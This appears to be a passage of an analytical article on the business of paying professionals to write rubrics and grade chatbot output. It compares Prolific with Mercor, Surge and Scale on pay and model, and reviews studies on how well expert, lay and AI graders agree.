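For years AI developers mostly bought simple labels from large crowds of workers, who marked the cars in a photograph or sorted reviews into positive and negative. Training chatbots required more skilled work. Thousands of workers at companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI wrote the replies a helpful assistant would give and scored the chatbot's own, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them".

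By about 2025, developers had begun to worry that this method was reaching its limits. Their chatbots sounded clever but weren't reliable enough for much real work. Programming was the exception, because developers can run code to see whether it works, and a model can learn from the results by trial and error. Nobody can test a financial analysis or an advert that way. Developers therefore paid professionals, billions of dollars in all, to write down in detail what good work looks like in their fields.

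Such a list of criteria is usually called a rubric. A rubric for legal advice might give points for naming the right deadline and deduct them for citing a repealed law. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares the work to designing a bar exam. Once a lawyer has written the rubric, an AI model can use it to grade thousands of answers.

White, Prolific's chief operating officer, described the same shift in her interview with Asplund. She said labs used to want large, broad pools for simple annotation, but for the previous 12 to 18 months they had concentrated on linguists, scientists and people with PhDs.

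### Lean users in 2023

Some of Prolific's customers wanted people with rare skills well before that. In April 2023 Samara Zauhy of Prolific told an online forum for users of Lean that some of the company's "biggest partners" were looking for people like them. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. The forum discussion *Paid studies to formalize math problems in Lean* (Cha, Zauhy and colleagues, 2023) shows how the project went.

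In May Prolific offered £25 an hour for translating mathematical problems into Lean. In late June one participant reported that the rate was now "40/hr", without giving a currency, and another reported that the task was now to prove the statements. Bolton Bailey gave up on two problems after forty minutes each, then finished an easier one, but Prolific had already timed the task out. Bailey wrote that an hour wasn't enough for almost any of the problems. Other people had trouble with the identity check. One was a Chinese user who usually lived in Norway, whose account Prolific suspended soon after sign-up.

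Prolific built its system for short surveys, where researchers can predict fairly well how long people will take. It is much harder to predict how long a proof will take. In July, Prolific added a 50-minute Lean test that paid about £18 and gave people who did well access to more tasks. Language experts now take their test unpaid.

During the discussion, Johan Commelin asked why Prolific didn't let bots compete, since that seemed to be "the end goal", though he doubted they could earn anything yet. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of AI agents wrote it in Lean in 11 days under one researcher.

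AI can therefore do the kind of work that Prolific's customers were paying people for in 2023. Developers may still want Lean experts to check that a formal statement means what the mathematician intended, since Lean can only confirm that its proof is valid.

### How Prolific's rivals work

Prolific's main rivals for expert work are Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Scale. Like Prolific, they recruit their own specialists. The biggest difference is who runs the project. On Prolific the customer usually writes the task, sets the pay and reviews the submissions, while the rivals mostly sell a managed service.

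The Chinese feature follows a writer it calls Katya through two projects at Mercor. A recruitment firm's advert for copywriting at $45 an hour led her to Mercor's site, where an AI interviewer named Melvin asked about her CV. She signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software. Mercor added her to a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing chatbot questions, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria. Other workers reviewed the results. Nobody told her which company the data was for. The project stopped after two days, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. Mercor's next offer came on a Sunday evening, with a training call 45 minutes after she signed.

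Prolific's experts have no guarantee of work either, but they choose individual studies instead of joining a project team. A customer on Prolific can see who qualifies and what each person earns. White calls managed services a "black box" and says they take weeks or months to deliver what Prolific can deliver in hours. She is describing her competitors, and Prolific sells managed services too. Some customers also have good reason to want a managed service. For example, a lab that needs several hundred lawyers to write rubrics may not want to answer all their questions itself.

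White said that Prolific rarely needed to recruit from outside its existing pool and had only recently begun to do so, for a few specific skills. Its many job adverts in 2026 suggest that it now recruits more like its rivals do.

Mercor is much larger than Prolific. It pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Over a year that would be about $1.5 billion, roughly four times Sacra's estimate of Prolific's annualised revenue. The daily total averages about $133 per contractor, or an hour and a half of work at $90 an hour.

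The published sizes of the networks are less useful. Mercor counts more than five million experts, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*, so fewer than one in a hundred of them are working at any time. White gave two figures for Prolific's waiting list in the same interview, over one million people and two million.

### What the rivals pay

AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects hourly rates from suppliers' public job boards. These are some of its medians for the four weeks to 4 December 2026.

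| Supplier | Kind of work | Median advertised pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Surge | Law, medicine and finance | $300 |
| Surge | Finance and accounting | $180 |
| Handshake | Medicine and nursing | $180 |
| Handshake | Red-teaming and AI safety | $95 |
| Handshake | Maths and science | $75 |
| Mercor | Red-teaming and AI safety | $50 |

Some adverts offer higher rates. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that rate for civil rights attorneys. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) gives rates of $150 and above for a group of platforms that includes Mercor, Surge and Scale's Outlier.

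Prolific recommends at least $100 an hour for healthcare professionals and advertises up to $150 for doctors, both below Handshake's median for medicine and nursing. For science, its recommended $50 is also lower than Handshake's $75. But the medians don't show how many hours of work anyone gets, and a supplier can advertise a high rate for a job that lasts two days.

### Meta's investment in Scale

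In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to work on Meta's AI. OpenAI began to phase out its work with Scale and Google reportedly planned to leave, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). Some in the industry feared that Meta would learn what its rivals were developing.

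The fear was reasonable, because a supplier of training data learns a lot about its customers' plans. If a lab suddenly orders thousands of rubrics on tax law, its supplier can guess what the next model is meant to be good at.

OpenAI denied it was leaving for this reason, as TechRepublic's *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* reports. Scale's finance chief said the company was "not captive to Meta". By November 2025, however, Scale's website listed Meta as a customer but not OpenAI, Google or xAI, according to CNBC's *Scale AI's life after Meta deal has been rocky* (2025).

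Scale's rivals quickly said they had gained business. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, spoke of a "huge influx" of Scale's customers. White said many customers had left Scale over concerns about its independence and that some of their work had come to Prolific, but she gave no figures.

Asplund names two of Prolific's investors, Partech and Oxford Science Enterprises, and neither develops AI models. That removes the particular worry about Meta, but Prolific still works for several competing labs. Customers who run their own studies can limit what it learns. If they send experts to their own evaluation software, Prolific sees the filters, the pay and the study's description, but not the answers. Prolific sees more when customers use its managed service.

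### Whether experts judge better than laypeople or AI

A developer who pays a clinician $100 an hour will want to know whether a layperson at $12 an hour, or an AI model for even less, would have made the same judgment.

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, compared all three on emotional support. They had a chatbot respond in three styles to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice, which produced nearly 9,000 replies. Raters checked a sample of the replies for several behaviours, including "endorsing", where the chatbot simply accepts the user's view of what happened and who was to blame.

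The majority vote of lay raters caught only 60% of the replies that both clinically trained raters had marked as endorsing, and correctly cleared 86% of the others. At those rates, in a batch of 100 replies of which 30 endorse, laypeople would catch 18, miss 12 and wrongly flag about 10. They also found replies in the style of a friend about as helpful as replies in the style of a therapist, although the friend-style replies endorsed more.

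The two AI graders, working from definitions that a clinical psychologist had helped write, did much better and agreed substantially with the clinically trained raters. The study is good evidence for having an expert design the test, but weaker evidence for paying experts to grade every answer.

*PRBench* (2025) reports similar results. Two experts and several AI models marked whether answers to 101 professional tasks met the criteria in a rubric. The experts agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.589, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best AI graders agreed with the experts at about 0.60.

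AI graders do worse when they have to notice what is missing from an answer. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested whether AI graders could tell complete medical answers from incomplete ones. They scored between 0.49 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. When a grader and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), AI graders generally picked the same best model as clinical specialists but ranked the others quite differently.

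Generalists may be easier to replace with AI graders. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 Prolific participants rated 900 chatbot replies, about five ratings per reply. An AI grader agreed with the average human score more closely than individual participants agreed with the average of the others. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.583 for the AI grader and 0.320 for the participants.

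### A study that used Prolific's specialists

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, recruited medical experts and fact-checkers through Prolific, relying on its certification, to find factual errors in chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. A group of medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers had already checked the answers, as had GPT-5. Prolific's specialists then reviewed 834 sections, and the earlier reviewers had disagreed about nearly all of them.

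In about 70% of the comparisons, the medical expert marked an error where the earlier reviewer had marked none, and the reverse happened in under 3%. GPT-5 came closer to the medical experts' judgments, reaching the same verdict on 72% of the sections and missing an error they had marked on 21%.

These figures probably overstate how well both the experts and GPT-5 performed. Cecil and Freedman chose sections where someone suspected an error, and the experts read earlier comments, including GPT-5's, before giving their final verdicts. The study also had no answer key to check the experts' verdicts against.

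Two medical experts independently judged 114 of the sections and agreed on 81% of them, but this was barely above chance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.05). The experts marked errors in about 89% of their verdicts, and two people marking errors at random at that rate would agree about 80% of the time. A customer who took one expert's verdict as the truth would be overconfident.

Experts can agree far more than this. For *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), 15 engineers and other domain experts, three for each of five branches of engineering, checked 300 AI solutions to exam-style problems. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.78 on individual reasoning steps and 0.97 on final answers. When experts marked some of the work a second time, their agreement with their own earlier marks was 0.83 on a similar measure, only slightly higher than their agreement with one another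 on reasoning steps.

A developer can probably rely on one engineer to mark a final answer, because engineering problems of this kind usually have one right answer. Medical advice often doesn't, so the developer should pay two or three clinicians to judge it when it is disputed.

Gull and colleagues also found a kind of error that AI graders are bad at catching. They took 60 sound solutions and misstated a rule or formula in each without changing any of the numbers. Four AI graders labelled at most about a third of these as errors. These solutions still reach the right answer, so a developer who checks only the result would miss the mistake too.

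### How long the demand will last

White told Asplund that the labs' focus on specialised expertise "won't last forever", because models are already overtaking the experts who trained them. She expects developers to want people for their personality and knowledge of a culture instead. For example, a content moderator might need resilience, and other work might require staying calm under pressure. Denison, writing for Prolific in August 2026, argues that as models get better at general tasks, further progress increasingly depends on people with very specific knowledge.

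Prolific stands to gain from both predictions. It can't match Mercor's numbers, but it has detailed profiles of 200,000 people, which would be valuable if personality mattered more than credentials. Denison was advertising Prolific's pool of healthcare experts. White and Denison also disagree less than it appears, since White said elsewhere in the interview that the need for expertise "isn't going away anytime soon" and named healthcare as an example.

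The case for Denison is stronger in the short term. AI graders still miss omissions in medical answers and false rules in engineering ones. Suppliers still advertise very high rates, and Mercor's valuation has doubled to $20 billion in 2026. Investors can be wrong, though, and $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys may only mean that labs have already bought the more common kinds of legal knowledge.

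White's doubts seem more plausible over the long term. The Lean proof shows how quickly AI can take over a skill when a computer can check the results. Rubrics extend that kind of checking to other professions, and each rubric could save many hours of expert grading. Foody told Advisor Perspectives that Mercor would increase its contractors "by many orders of magnitude". Three orders of magnitude would mean 30 million people, which is hard to believe if AI does more of the grading.

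Her idea of what comes next is less certain. AI can already predict a crowd's average opinion fairly well, and Chi and colleagues' lay raters often missed a fault that a warm tone concealed. Developers would still need people to show how opinions differ between cultures, as PRISM did, because an average hides those differences. But they could recruit many of those people at ordinary rates, which would earn Prolific far less per hour than clinical work does.
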